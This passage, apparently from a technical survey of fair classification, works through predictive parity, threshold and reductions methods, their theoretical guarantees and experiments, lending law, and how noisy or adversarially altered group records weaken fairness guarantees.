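If only the lower bound matters, ζ is zero and the group's threshold is (0.5 + νℓ)/(1 + ν), a weighted average of 0.5 and ℓ. With ℓ = 0.8 and ν = 1, the lender approves everyone in the group who scores above 0.65.

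If ν is zero and ζ is greater than 1, the upper bound makes approval less likely as the score rises. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) proved in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* that the most accurate classifier under predictive parity can refuse a group's best-qualified members.

Suppose a large group has 500 applicants who score 0.6 and 500 who score 0.3, while a small group has five who score 0.9 and five who score 0.6. A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 has a PPV of 60% in the large group and 75% in the small one. It can't raise the large group's PPV, because nobody there scores above 0.6. If it approves someone in each group, it can make the two PPVs exactly equal only by refusing the five people in the small group who score 0.9 and approving the five who score 0.6.

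This is a serious objection to exact predictive parity as a general rule, but Zeng and colleagues also give a condition that excludes such cases. Under the most accurate unconstrained classifier, the lowest PPV of any group must be at least as high as the highest prevalence in any group. When this holds, every optimal classifier approves the highest scorers in each group. The example fails this condition because its lowest PPV, 60%, is below the small group's prevalence of 75%. The condition tends to hold when approvals are selective, as in university admissions. Zeng and colleagues tried to predict 27 attributes from photographs of celebrities and found that only one, "young", violated it.

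When the condition holds, predictive parity often lowers accuracy only slightly. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, two groups had prevalences of 20% and 60%. Their own method, which sets a threshold for each group, reduced their measure of the PPV gap from 0.113 to 0.038, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.8%.

Users of the tau-rule must also choose whether to apply it to the PPV or the false discovery rate. These add up to one, so if one is equal across groups, so is the other, but their ratios can be very different. The earlier lender, with 200 applicants from each group, had PPVs of 94% and 80%, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the 80% rule. Its false discovery rates were 5.9% and 20%, a ratio of 0.29. Celis and colleagues used the false discovery rate in their experiments.

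### What the method guarantees on real data

So far, the lender has known everyone's true score. In practice, it has only a sample of past applicants. Celis and colleagues' algorithm fits an estimated distribution D̂ to the sample and then solves all the problems as if D̂ were the true distribution D. Their Theorem 3.4 limits the damage from errors in D̂. It measures the effect of these errors on group rates by

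κ = 2 × max |q_i(f) under D̂ − q_i(f) under D|

where the maximum covers every group and every classifier in the model class. The theorem compares the algorithm's output f with a classifier f*, which has the lowest true error among those that satisfy a stricter rule:

lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate + κ

The output then satisfies two inequalities under the true distribution:

Pr[f ≠ Y] ≤ Pr[f* ≠ Y] + 2 d_TV(D̂, D)

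lowest rate ≥ τ × highest rate − ε − κ

Here d_TV is the total variation distance. The output classifier's error exceeds that of f* by at most twice the distance between the estimated and true distributions, and its lowest group rate falls below what the tau-rule requires by at most ε + κ.

In the proof, f* satisfies the tau-rule under the true distribution D with a margin of κ, so it still satisfies the ordinary tau-rule under the estimated distribution D̂. The algorithm could therefore have chosen f*, so the classifier it does choose must be at least as accurate under D̂. Each classifier's error differs between D and D̂ by at most d_TV, so the chosen classifier's error under D exceeds that of f* by at most 2·d_TV.

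Suppose τ is 0.8, ε is 0.01, κ is 0.05 and d_TV is 0.02. If the highest selection rate is 50%, the theorem guarantees that the lowest is at least 34%, a ratio of 0.68. It also guarantees that the classifier's error is at most four percentage points higher than f*'s.

This second guarantee depends on how good f* is, and the stricter rule can exclude the classifiers a lender would most want. The rule requires the lowest rate to be at least κ/(1 − τ), which is 25% with these numbers. A lender that wants to approve only 10% of applicants can't learn much from a comparison with a classifier that approves at least 25% of every group. If κ is above 0.2, no classifier satisfies the stricter rule at τ = 0.8, and the theorem gives no guarantee about the error. At τ = 1, any positive κ has this effect. The rule is even stranger for false discovery rates, because it requires f* to be wrong about at least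 a quarter of its approvals in every group.

κ can also be large when D̂ looks accurate overall. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a total variation distance of 0.02 can conceal an error of 20 percentage points in that group's selection rate, which makes κ 0.4. For PPV and the false discovery rate, the maximum includes classifiers that approve only one rare kind of applicant. If the estimated score for that kind is 0.9 and the true score is 0.6, κ is at least 0.6. The theorem is therefore weakest for the criteria that set the method apart from earlier ones.

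These are worst cases, and the classifier the algorithm chooses may do much better. Celis and colleagues expect D̂ to be close to D when the sample is large. That is reasonable if the chosen type of model can represent the true distribution, but if it can't, more data won't fix the mismatch. The theorem also assumes that the people in the sample come from the same distribution as the people the classifier will be used on.

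### Experiments

Celis and colleagues tested the algorithm on Adult, the German credit data and COMPAS. The protected attribute was sex in the first two and race in COMPAS. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing, repeated this five times, and averaged the results. They set ε to 0.01 and estimated the distribution with Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed among people with the same label.

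The table gives the results on Adult. Each constrained row includes only classifiers that reached a ratio of at least 0.8 on a target criterion. For the last row, that criterion was the selection rate.

| Constraint | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio | False-discovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Selection rate | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| False discovery rate | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
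| Both | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The selection-rate constraint worked as intended but lowered accuracy considerably, to 0.77, which is barely better than the 0.76 or so from predicting a low income for everyone. A competing method by Zafar and colleagues reached a selection-rate ratio of 0.83 with an accuracy of 0.79. Celis and colleagues think their simple model of the distribution probably explains their lower accuracy, and expect a better-tuned model to help.

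The Adult dataset was an easy test for the false-discovery constraint because the unconstrained classifier already had a false-discovery ratio of 0.84. Equalising selection rates nearly halved that ratio. Such a conflict is to be expected when 31% of men and 11% of women in the data have high incomes.

With both constraints, the classifier was less accurate than a coin toss. It had probably met them by predicting a high income for far too many people. A classifier that predicted a high income for everyone would have a selection-rate ratio of 1. Its false discovery rates would be 69% for men and 89% for women, a ratio of 0.78, but its PPV ratio would be only 0.36, compared with 0.34 for the actual classifier. A classifier can therefore have a high false-discovery ratio while being wrong about most of the people it selects in both groups.

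The German data gave better results. The false-discovery ratio on the test data met or came very close to every target, and its highest value was about 0.99, compared with at most about 0.85 for the other methods. The selection-rate version also met nearly all its targets, falling slightly short only when tau was close to 1.

On COMPAS, the method's false-discovery ratio never rose much above 0.80, whatever the target, while Hardt and colleagues' method reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues believe their estimated distribution fitted this dataset poorly, and that the loss of fairness is what Theorem 3.4 predicts. This is plausible, but the theorem only allows for such a loss and doesn't show that a poor fit caused it. Running the same algorithm with a more flexible model of the distribution would test this directly.

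In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) later compared 13 fair-classification methods, including the predictive-parity version of Celis and colleagues' algorithm, on the same three datasets. They found that methods improved the fairness criterion they targeted but had unpredictable effects on others, and that accuracy fell more when the unconstrained classifier did especially badly on the targeted criterion. The accuracy result matches the difference between the two single constraints on Adult. But predictive parity wasn't among their five fairness measures, so the comparison doesn't show how well the algorithm achieved it.

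AIF360 and Holistic AI's *ρ-Fair Method* both provide the algorithm. The AIF360 version supports only selection rates and false discovery rates. The theory covers other criteria too, but anyone who wants to use them has to program the corresponding optimisation. The AIF360 version may also be slow. In the discussion of the original code, AIF360's *Added algorithms and test file for Celis et al. paper*, a reviewer remarked that the demonstration took too long to run.

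## How does the choice of model class affect the result?

Celis and colleagues' formulas describe the most accurate fair classifier among all possible rules, but developers usually choose from a narrower set. A lender may want a scorecard with a few items that its staff can explain, and a bank that buys scores from a vendor can only set the cut-offs. Such limits affect how accurate a fair classifier can be, and they determine whether a developer can adjust a model after training or has to build the fairness constraint into training.

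### Adjusting a finished score

Post-processing adjusts a model's outputs after training. Hardt and colleagues proved that it can be as good as any other method if the model's score is each person's true chance of a positive label, given all the features and the group. The result holds for any loss function and any criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of group, label and decision.

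Any fair classifier, however complicated, can be replaced by a rule that uses only the applicant's true score and group and is exactly as fair and as accurate. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same group and true score and applies the original classifier to that person's features. The two people are equally likely to repay, so every group's selection rate and error rates stay the same.

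For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the best such rule again uses a separate threshold for each group, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes.

Equalised odds is harder because a single threshold per group rarely equalises both error rates. Suppose a lender's best threshold for group B approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. The lender has better information about group A, so it could approve 80% of repayers there while still approving only 20% of defaulters. To satisfy equalised odds, it has to make its decisions about group A worse. It could approve everyone in group A above a strict threshold that admits half of the repayers and no defaulters, and then approve a random fifth of the rest of the group. This brings group A to 60% and 20% as well, but it gives loans to some poor risks while refusing better ones.

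Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with people divided into four racial groups, to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by meeting different fairness criteria. They imagined a lender that makes money on a borrower only if the chance of repayment is above 82%. It would have kept 92.8% of its maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

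### When adjustment comes too late

A restricted model class may not contain the true score, and then the proof no longer applies. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which post-processing does very badly. In a lending version, half of all applicants repay. Among repayers, 90% belong to group A and 80% have a clean payment record. Among defaulters, 10% belong to group A and 20% have a clean record. Group and record are independent among repayers and among defaulters. The table gives the repayment rate for each combination of group and record.

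| | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97% | 69% |
| Group B | 31% | 3% |

The most accurate rule approves everyone in group A and refuses everyone in group B, and it misjudges 10% of applicants. Suppose the lender keeps only these decisions and adjusts them to satisfy equalised odds. The decisions contain no information except each person's group, so the lender can only approve the same random share of both groups, which is wrong half the time. If it had imposed equalised odds during training, it would have found the rule that approves everyone with a clean record, which satisfies the constraint and misjudges only 20% of applicants.

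Keeping the scores would have prevented this. With a threshold of 80% for group A and 20% for group B, the lender would have approved exactly the people with clean records.

But if the scorecard may use only one item, the most accurate choice is group, because it predicts repayment slightly better than the payment record does. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, and no choice of thresholds can recover the information in the payment record. The adjusted scorecard has a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as giving everyone a 50% chance of repaying. A scorecard that used only the payment record would have an error of 0.16 and would satisfy equalised odds without adjustment.

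Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally need to account for fairness during training. They propose training with a fairness constraint on one half of the data, then using the other half to correct any remaining disparity. However, they also prove that finding the best fair classifier is computationally intractable in general.

### Training as a game

The method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* leaves the hardest computation to an existing training program. It treats fair classification as a game between a learner, which picks a classifier from the model class, and a constraint-setter, which picks penalties. The learner tries to minimise the following total, and the constraint-setter tries to maximise it:

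error + Σ λₖ × (violation of constraint k − allowed violation)

Each λ is the penalty for violating one constraint. The penalties can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed a limit B. In every round, the constraint-setter increases the penalties on constraints that the classifiers so far have violated, and the learner trains a new classifier with the updated penalties. The game approaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its choice.

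The learner can handle the penalties by weighting the training examples. Suppose two groups are equally large, the target is demographic parity, and the classifiers so far have approved too many people from group A. The penalties might add 0.2 to the loss for each approval in group A and subtract 0.2 for each approval in group B. This is the same as counting each repayer in group B 1.2 times and each defaulter 0.8 times, and doing the reverse in group A. If an adjustment is greater than 1, some labels flip, much as they do in massaging. Any training program that accepts weights can do this, and the resulting classifier doesn't need the applicant's group as an input.

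With these weights, the learner would use a threshold of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B if the model class contained every group-aware rule. When the class contains only linear models, the learner chooses the one with the lowest weighted error.

The final output is a randomized classifier. For each decision, the program randomly picks one of the classifiers trained along the way and applies it. A restricted model class may need this randomization because it may contain no single classifier that is both fair and useful. For example, one classifier might select 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another might do the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss selects 50% of each group.

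A lottery can also give two applicants with identical features different answers. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, note that this may be hard to justify in areas such as criminal justice. As an alternative, Agarwal and colleagues try a grid of penalties and keep the best single classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid has one dimension. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, and they thought searching it would take too much computation.

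Their main theorem covers sampling error. For most common model classes, and with demographic parity as the target, the following hold with high probability:

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier in the class + Õ(1/√n)

difference between a group's selection rate and the overall rate ≤ Õ(1/√n_g)

Here n is the number of training examples, n_g is the number from that group, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. A group with 1% as many members as another has a margin about ten times as wide. For equalised odds, n_g counts only the group's repayers or only its defaulters, so the margins are wider still. The omitted constants are also larger for richer model classes, so a larger class may contain a better fair classifier, but the lender needs more data to find it.

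Unlike the theorem of Celis and colleagues, this one doesn't require an accurate model of the whole population. It assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. The experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which only approximately minimize that error.

The theorem also allows up to about 26 million rounds with two groups, demographic parity, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01. The program stops as soon as it reaches the tolerance, which may happen far earlier, but Xian and Zhao were limited to 50 rounds on COMPAS and 20 on larger datasets. The method did well on Adult but less well on a much larger census dataset, and they attribute the weaker result to the limited number of rounds.

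### Which works better in practice?

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with post-processing on four datasets. Post-processing removed nearly all the disparity, but it sometimes made more mistakes than their method at a similar level of disparity. Many researchers still expect this result. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that constrained training typically achieves the best trade-off between fairness and usefulness.

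Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that earlier comparisons often put post-processing at a disadvantage. Researchers usually required it to equalise error rates exactly, while allowing other methods some slack. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could win because its model produced better scores, even if it handled fairness no better.

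Fairness methods are hard to compare when they allow different gaps in error rates between groups or start from different underlying models. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem with a version of post-processing that allows any chosen gap. They addressed the second with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair, drops the fairness constraint and sets each group's threshold to maximise accuracy. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's underlying scores are.

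The study combined four types of model with five fairness methods, including both versions of the reductions approach, and also trained the four types without any constraint. It trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 different settings, which gave 1,000 models per dataset. The main data were five prediction tasks from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. A survey of medical spending and some variations brought the total to 11 scenarios and 11,000 models.

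"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" selected the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing on each dataset, then set group-specific thresholds for it at each permitted gap in error rates. On every dataset, the selected model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best scores was trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may benefit from using more computation, since one version of the reductions approach took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

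Cruz and Hardt's result also fits with Woodworth and colleagues' example. Post-processing is optimal when the model comes close to the true score, which boosted trees trained on a million rows of census data probably do, but a one-item scorecard does not. Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of data and only equalised odds, so their result may not hold for a lender with a small dataset or a hospital working with images.

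More recent studies support parts of their conclusion:

- *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) turned training-time methods into adjustments of a finished model and matched their results almost exactly.
- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic data, with noise added to protect people's privacy. Post-processing was more reliable there than changing the data or the training.
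- *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tried constrained training followed by post-processing. The combination generally performed somewhere between the two methods used alone.

The broadest recent comparison, *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It tested seven methods, including group-specific thresholds, grid search and the algorithm of Celis and colleagues, on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with 5,440 trained models. No method was consistently best, and many interventions changed the results by no more than 0.01. But the study applied the thresholds to logistic regression, not to the most accurate model available, and ranked the methods without first matching them for fairness. The results show how much depends on the dataset, but they don't directly test Cruz and Hardt's claim.

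Adjusting thresholds to equalise selection rates can also widen the gap between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a standard tool for this on 21 pairs of model and dataset. The tool narrowed the gap between the most and least selected groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was initially less than 5 points.

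Most of the failures at the high end came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. (Five of these used the same law school data, so they aren't independent.)

The last failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. It had memorised its training data, so its scores there were misleadingly good, and thresholds chosen on the same data widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. Thresholds chosen on held-out students cut the gap to 0.7 points. Anyone who uses post-processing should therefore set thresholds on data the model hasn't seen.

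### What a group-blind model gives up

Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group. A group-blind model can still change the groups' selection rates, but only through features related to group membership.

Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, and wants to approve 250 of each. A group-aware lender can approve 50 more people in group B and 50 fewer in group A, which changes 100 decisions. A group-blind lender knows only that 80% of applicants in the south of the city belong to group B and 80% in the north belong to group A. It can be more lenient in the south and stricter in the north.

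If the affected applicants are typical of their districts, every 10 extra approvals in the south go to eight people in group B and two in group A. Every 10 extra refusals in the north affect eight people in group A and two in group B. The lender must make about 83 changes in each district, or 167 in total, to reach 250 approvals per group. About 17 people in group B lose a loan because they live in the north, even though the aim was to help their group.

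The number of decisions the lender has to change rises quickly as the features reveal less about group membership. If the districts were split 60 to 40, the lender would have to change 500 decisions. A group-blind model therefore needs the proxies for group membership that methods such as fair representations try to remove.

A classifier that doesn't use group membership isn't always much worse than one that does. In the example of Woodworth and colleagues, the best fair rule uses only the payment record, so a lender that never saw the group would do just as well. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, a lender that used one threshold for every race kept 99.3% of its maximum profit. But that lender didn't have to meet a fairness constraint, and Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white applicants who would have repaid.

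Xian and Zhao proved that, even with more than two outcomes, the best group-blind rule has the form Celis and colleagues found, a score adjusted for the person's likely group. For equalised odds, the rule requires the probability of each combination of group and label. A developer can therefore train ordinary predictors first and adjust their outputs for fairness afterwards, even without knowing a new applicant's group.

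The optimality result assumes that these predictions are exact. Let ε be the average error in the group predictions, relative to the group's share of the population. If the permitted disparity is α, the actual disparity can be as high as α + ε, and the error rate can rise by up to 2ε/(α + ε). With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.1, that is 33 percentage points. With α = 0.02, it is 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. The model can still meet a demographic parity target with vague group predictions if they are calibrated. This means, for example, that 70% of the people with a predicted 70% chance of being in group B are in it, and that this also holds among people with the same predicted chance of a positive label.

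In Xian and Zhao's experiments on five tasks, group-aware models were generally more accurate than group-blind ones at the same level of fairness. The exceptions came under the strictest constraints, and the researchers suspect that errors in the predictions caused them.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proved that the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision-maker's goals always use group-specific thresholds, if the model class allows them. A complex model trained under a fairness constraint will therefore tend to treat groups differently, even if nobody wrote separate thresholds into it.

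### What the law allows

Group-specific thresholds face the clearest legal obstacles in hiring and lending, two of the most common examples in fairness research. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on similar grounds, and Regulation B, which implements it, generally bars them from considering race or sex when assessing applications. As Narla notes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't adopt the 80% rule, so lenders can't use that rule to justify separate thresholds.

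A group-blind model trained under a constraint is easier to reconcile with these laws because it never receives the applicant's race or sex. It still isn't necessarily legally safe, because its developers used group records to choose it, and someone could challenge a model designed to use postcodes as a stand-in for race.

EU equality law likewise treats less favourable treatment because of race or sex as direct discrimination. In 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums. Developers have more freedom to use group records to test and correct a model. The EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't give them general permission to decide applications by group.

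## What if people's group membership is recorded wrongly?

Every method so far requires records of people's group membership, at least during training or testing. These records are often wrong. People misreport their details, clerks make mistakes, and analysts may guess applicants' race from surnames and addresses when nobody has asked for it.

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups and approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.5. Its records put a random 20% of each group in the other one. (The numbers are invented.)

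| | Approved | Applicants | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as A | 240 from A + 30 from B = 270 | 500 | 54% |
| Recorded as B | 60 from A + 120 from B = 180 | 500 | 36% |

The recorded ratio is 0.67. Random errors mix the groups, which brings their recorded rates closer together and hides part of the disparity. If the lender changes its decisions until the recorded rates are 50% and 40%, it appears to meet the 80% rule, but the true rates are 53% and 37%, a ratio of 0.69.

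*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. One group is twice as large as the other, and a third of each group is recorded as belonging to the other. If a classifier approves everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one, the true ratio of approval rates is 0, but the ratio calculated from the records is 0.625.

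### Recovering the true rates

A lender that knows how often its records are wrong can undo the mixing. Let a and b be the true numbers of approved applicants in the two groups. The records imply that:

0.8a + 0.2b = 270

0.2a + 0.8b = 180

The solution, a = 300 and b = 150, is correct. With more groups, the error rates form a matrix H, where H_ij is the probability that the records put a member of group i in group j. Multiplying the recorded counts by the transposed inverse of H gives estimates of the true counts. The same calculation corrects the group sizes, which will also be wrong if the groups differ in size or error rate.

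Celis and colleagues build this correction into training. For each group, their program estimates the top and bottom of the fraction that defines the rate, and then divides one by the other. Correcting the two parts separately lets the method handle the same wide range of criteria as the original meta-algorithm. The "denoised" constraint requires

lowest corrected rate ≥ (τ − δ) × highest corrected rate

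where δ is a small allowance for sampling error. The classifier doesn't use the group as an input, so wrong group records affect the constraint but not the measured accuracy.

A second constraint uses a number λ that the user must choose. For selection rates, the method assumes that the people whom the best fair classifier, f*, approves in each group make up at least a share λ of the whole population. If a group contains 20% of the population and f* approves half of it, λ can be 0.1. The program excludes classifiers that seem to fall clearly below this level. Without this limit, f* might approve only one person in some group, and with errors in the records, nobody could tell which person that was.

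The main theorem states that, with high probability on a large enough sample, the resulting classifier's training loss is no higher than that of f*, and its lowest true group rate is at least τ − 3δ times its highest. Both guarantees are for the people in the training data, with their correct groups.

The correction magnifies random variation, so it requires more data. With two groups, it multiplies the variation by 1/(1 − η_A − η_B), where η_A and η_B are the groups' error rates. This factor is 1.67 when both rates are 20% and 5 when both are 40%. The required sample grows roughly with the square of the factor, so 40% errors require about nine times as much data as 20% errors.

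A lender can't use the theorem to decide how much data to collect, because its constants are far too loose. For a linear classifier with 10 features, 20% errors, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed probability rises above zero only when the data covers about 700 billion people. The theorem is better read as showing that the method works in principle and which quantities make the problem harder.

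### If the error rates are wrong

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of H. If the lender believes 10% of its records are wrong when the true figure is 20%, it will calculate a ratio of 0.60 instead of 0.50. If it believes the figure is 30%, it will calculate 0.33. Celis and colleagues show that the guaranteed ratio falls in proportion to the largest error in H. In their experiments, with true error rates of 30% and a target ratio of 0.9, the method came close to the target when given the right rates and still averaged about 0.8 when given rates below 15%.

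Errors that are related to the decisions cause a more serious problem. Suppose an analyst guesses each person's group from their neighbourhood. Members of group B who live in mostly group A areas may be richer than the rest of their group, and members of group A who live in mostly group B areas may be poorer. The error rate is still 20% in each group, but now the lender approves 60 of the 100 wrongly recorded members of group B, and 30 of the 100 wrongly recorded members of group A.

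| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True selection rate | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Recorded selection rate | 66% | 24% | 0.36 |
| After correction with H | 80% | 10% | 0.13 |

Here the errors exaggerate the disparity, and the correction exaggerates it further, even though the lender knows the error rates exactly. Celis and colleagues leave errors that depend on other features to future work. This is a significant gap, because guessing race from surnames and addresses is one of the main reasons records are uncertain.

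### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Celis and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors to the group labels in two datasets. On Adult, they recorded 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women. On COMPAS, they used three racial groups, one with a 30% error rate and two with 10%. They repeated each experiment 50 times and gave the method the correct error rates. The table shows accuracy and the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest.

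| Method | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80%, ratio 0.31 | 67%, ratio 0.66 |
| Ordinary constraint, τ = 0.9 | 76%, ratio 0.68 | 58%, ratio 0.86 |
| Denoised constraint, τ = 0.7 | 77%, ratio 0.74 | 66%, ratio 0.73 |
| Denoised constraint, τ = 0.9 | 76%, ratio 0.85 | 55%, ratio 0.91 |

On Adult, the denoised constraint achieved a higher ratio than the ordinary one at the same accuracy. On COMPAS, the gain in the ratio was smaller and accuracy fell by another three points. On both datasets, the strict versions were about as accurate as always guessing the more common outcome. The looser target of 0.7 kept much more of the classifier's advantage over that baseline on COMPAS.

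The ratios in the table are also probably too high, because the researchers measured them on test data with the same kind of errors. If women make up about a third of Adult, a recorded ratio of 0.85 with these error rates corresponds to a true ratio of about 0.77. Other experiments avoid this problem. For example, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) flips 20% of the group records in the training data but none in the test data.

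The denoised method reached a false discovery rate ratio of 0.87 on Adult, while none of the alternatives exceeded 0.55. But the alternatives were all meant to equalise other rates, so there was no particular reason to expect them to do well on this one.

*FairSplit* (2026) trains a classifier on photographs of celebrities, with a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute. The method makes no allowance for wrong group records. To test the effect of such errors, the paper flips a random share of the group records and leaves the method's settings unchanged.

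| Training | Gap in selection rates | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 52.8 points | 84.5% |
| Correct records | 18.3 points | 80.4% |
| 10% flipped | 28.3 points | 82.8% |
| 30% flipped | 53.1 points | 85.5% |

With 30% of the records flipped, the fairness method had no visible effect. Random flips make the groups look more alike, so the penalty probably became too small to influence training. A heavier penalty might have helped, but a developer with only the flipped records would have had trouble seeing that it was needed.

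### Errors chosen by an adversary

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) drops the assumption that errors are random. It considers an adversary who sees the whole training set, knows which method the lender will use, and can change the recorded group of anyone they choose, up to a share η of the people. This is the paper's η-Hamming model. It covers both deliberate misreporting and accidental errors, whatever their pattern, as long as they affect no more than a share η of the records.

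Errors chosen by an adversary do far more damage than random ones. In the first example, the lender approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A and 150 of 500 in group B. An adversary who can change 10% of the records can relabel 100 approved applicants from group A as members of group B. The records then show 200 approvals out of 400 in group A and 250 out of 600 in group B. The recorded ratio is 0.83, so the lender passes the 80% rule even though the true ratio is 0.5. Random errors in 20% of the records raised the recorded ratio only to 0.67.

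No matrix can undo this, because the lender doesn't know whom the adversary chose. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi instead restrict the lender to classifiers whose fairness an adversary can't distort very much. They call a classifier s-stable if its true ratio divided by its recorded ratio always lies between s and 1/s. For selection rates, their program finds the classifier with the lowest recorded error that satisfies two constraints, apart from a small allowance for sampling:

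recorded ratio ≥ τ × ((1 − η/λ)/(1 + η/λ))²

share of all people who are approved and recorded in group i ≥ λ − η, for every group i

The second constraint provides stability, because a few false records can greatly change a group's selection rate only if the classifier approves few of its members. The first constraint is looser than the ordinary tau-rule so that the program doesn't exclude the best fair classifier, which the adversary may have made look less fair than it is. λ has the same meaning as before.

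If η is less than half of λ and the sample is large enough, the theorem guarantees, apart from a small sampling margin, that:

error ≤ error of the best fair classifier + 2η

true ratio ≥ τ − 8ητ/(λ − 2η)

Changing a share η of the group records can change a classifier's measured error by at most η. This leads to the 2η loss in the same way that the total variation distance is doubled in the original meta-algorithm's guarantee. If the classifiers are group-blind, their measured errors don't change, and this loss disappears.

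Wrong group records make the fairness guarantee much weaker. Suppose τ is 0.8 and λ is 0.1. If 0.1% of the records are wrong, the true ratio is guaranteed to be at least 0.73. This minimum falls to 0.44 if 0.5% are wrong and to zero if 1% are. In general, it is zero once η, the share of wrong records, reaches a tenth of λ.

### Why small groups suffer most

A classifier can't approve more people in a group than the group contains, so λ can't exceed the smallest group's share of the population. The fairness loss is of order η/λ, so a given number of wrong records does more harm when one group is small. Suppose again that the lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and that an adversary changes the recorded group of 20 approved people in every 1,000 from A to B.

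| Group B's share of applicants | True ratio | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

In the second case, group B has only 50 members, 15 of them approved. Counting 20 approved outsiders as members raises its recorded selection rate to 35 out of 70.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi also proved that no other method can avoid this problem. Without the lower limit λ, for any η above zero and a target ratio of 0.8, no method can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an error less than 50 percentage points above the best fair classifier's. The result covers common model classes such as decision trees.

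The proof uses three kinds of applicant. In the large group, nearly half are of the first kind, who all repay, and nearly half are of the second kind, who all default. The third kind is very rare. The small group contains only two kinds, in roughly equal numbers, and it is so small that the adversary can hide which two.

An accurate lender approves about half of the large group, so to be fair it must also approve about half of the small one, which means approving exactly one of the two kinds in it. But there are three kinds and only two possible decisions, so at least two kinds must get the same decision. If the small group consists of those two, the lender approves all of it or none of it, and the ratio is at most about 0.5. The lender can avoid this only by making the wrong decision for about half of the large group.

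Two further theorems apply when λ is known. If the model class includes enough group-aware classifiers, no method can guarantee an error less than η above the best fair classifier's. Any method that guarantees a fairness loss much smaller than η/λ risks an error almost 25 percentage points above the best.

These results match the method's own guarantees "up to a constant factor", but for fairness the constant is large. For example, when λ = 0.1, η = 0.1% and the target is exact parity, the method guarantees a ratio within 0.08 of the target, while the impossibility result rules out only guarantees closer than about 0.0006. A better method could therefore improve the fairness guarantee by a factor of more than 100.

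### Experiments with chosen errors

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi first compared their error-tolerant method with the earlier denoised method on 1,000 simulated people in two equal groups. They made the task easy: with correct records, the most accurate classifier was almost perfect and already had the target ratio of 0.8. Their adversary then recorded some members of one group as belonging to the other. It picked people whom the best fair classifier correctly rejected, starting with those furthest from that classifier's threshold.

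| Records changed | Denoised method | Error-tolerant method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% accuracy, ratio 0.80 | 98.5% accuracy, ratio 0.80 |
| 3% | 86% accuracy, ratio 0.79 | 100% accuracy, ratio 0.80 |
| 5% | 80% accuracy, ratio 0.80 | 99.9% accuracy, ratio 0.80 |

The denoised method stayed fair but unnecessarily lost 20 points of accuracy. The false records presumably made the accurate classifier look unfair, so the program rejected it.

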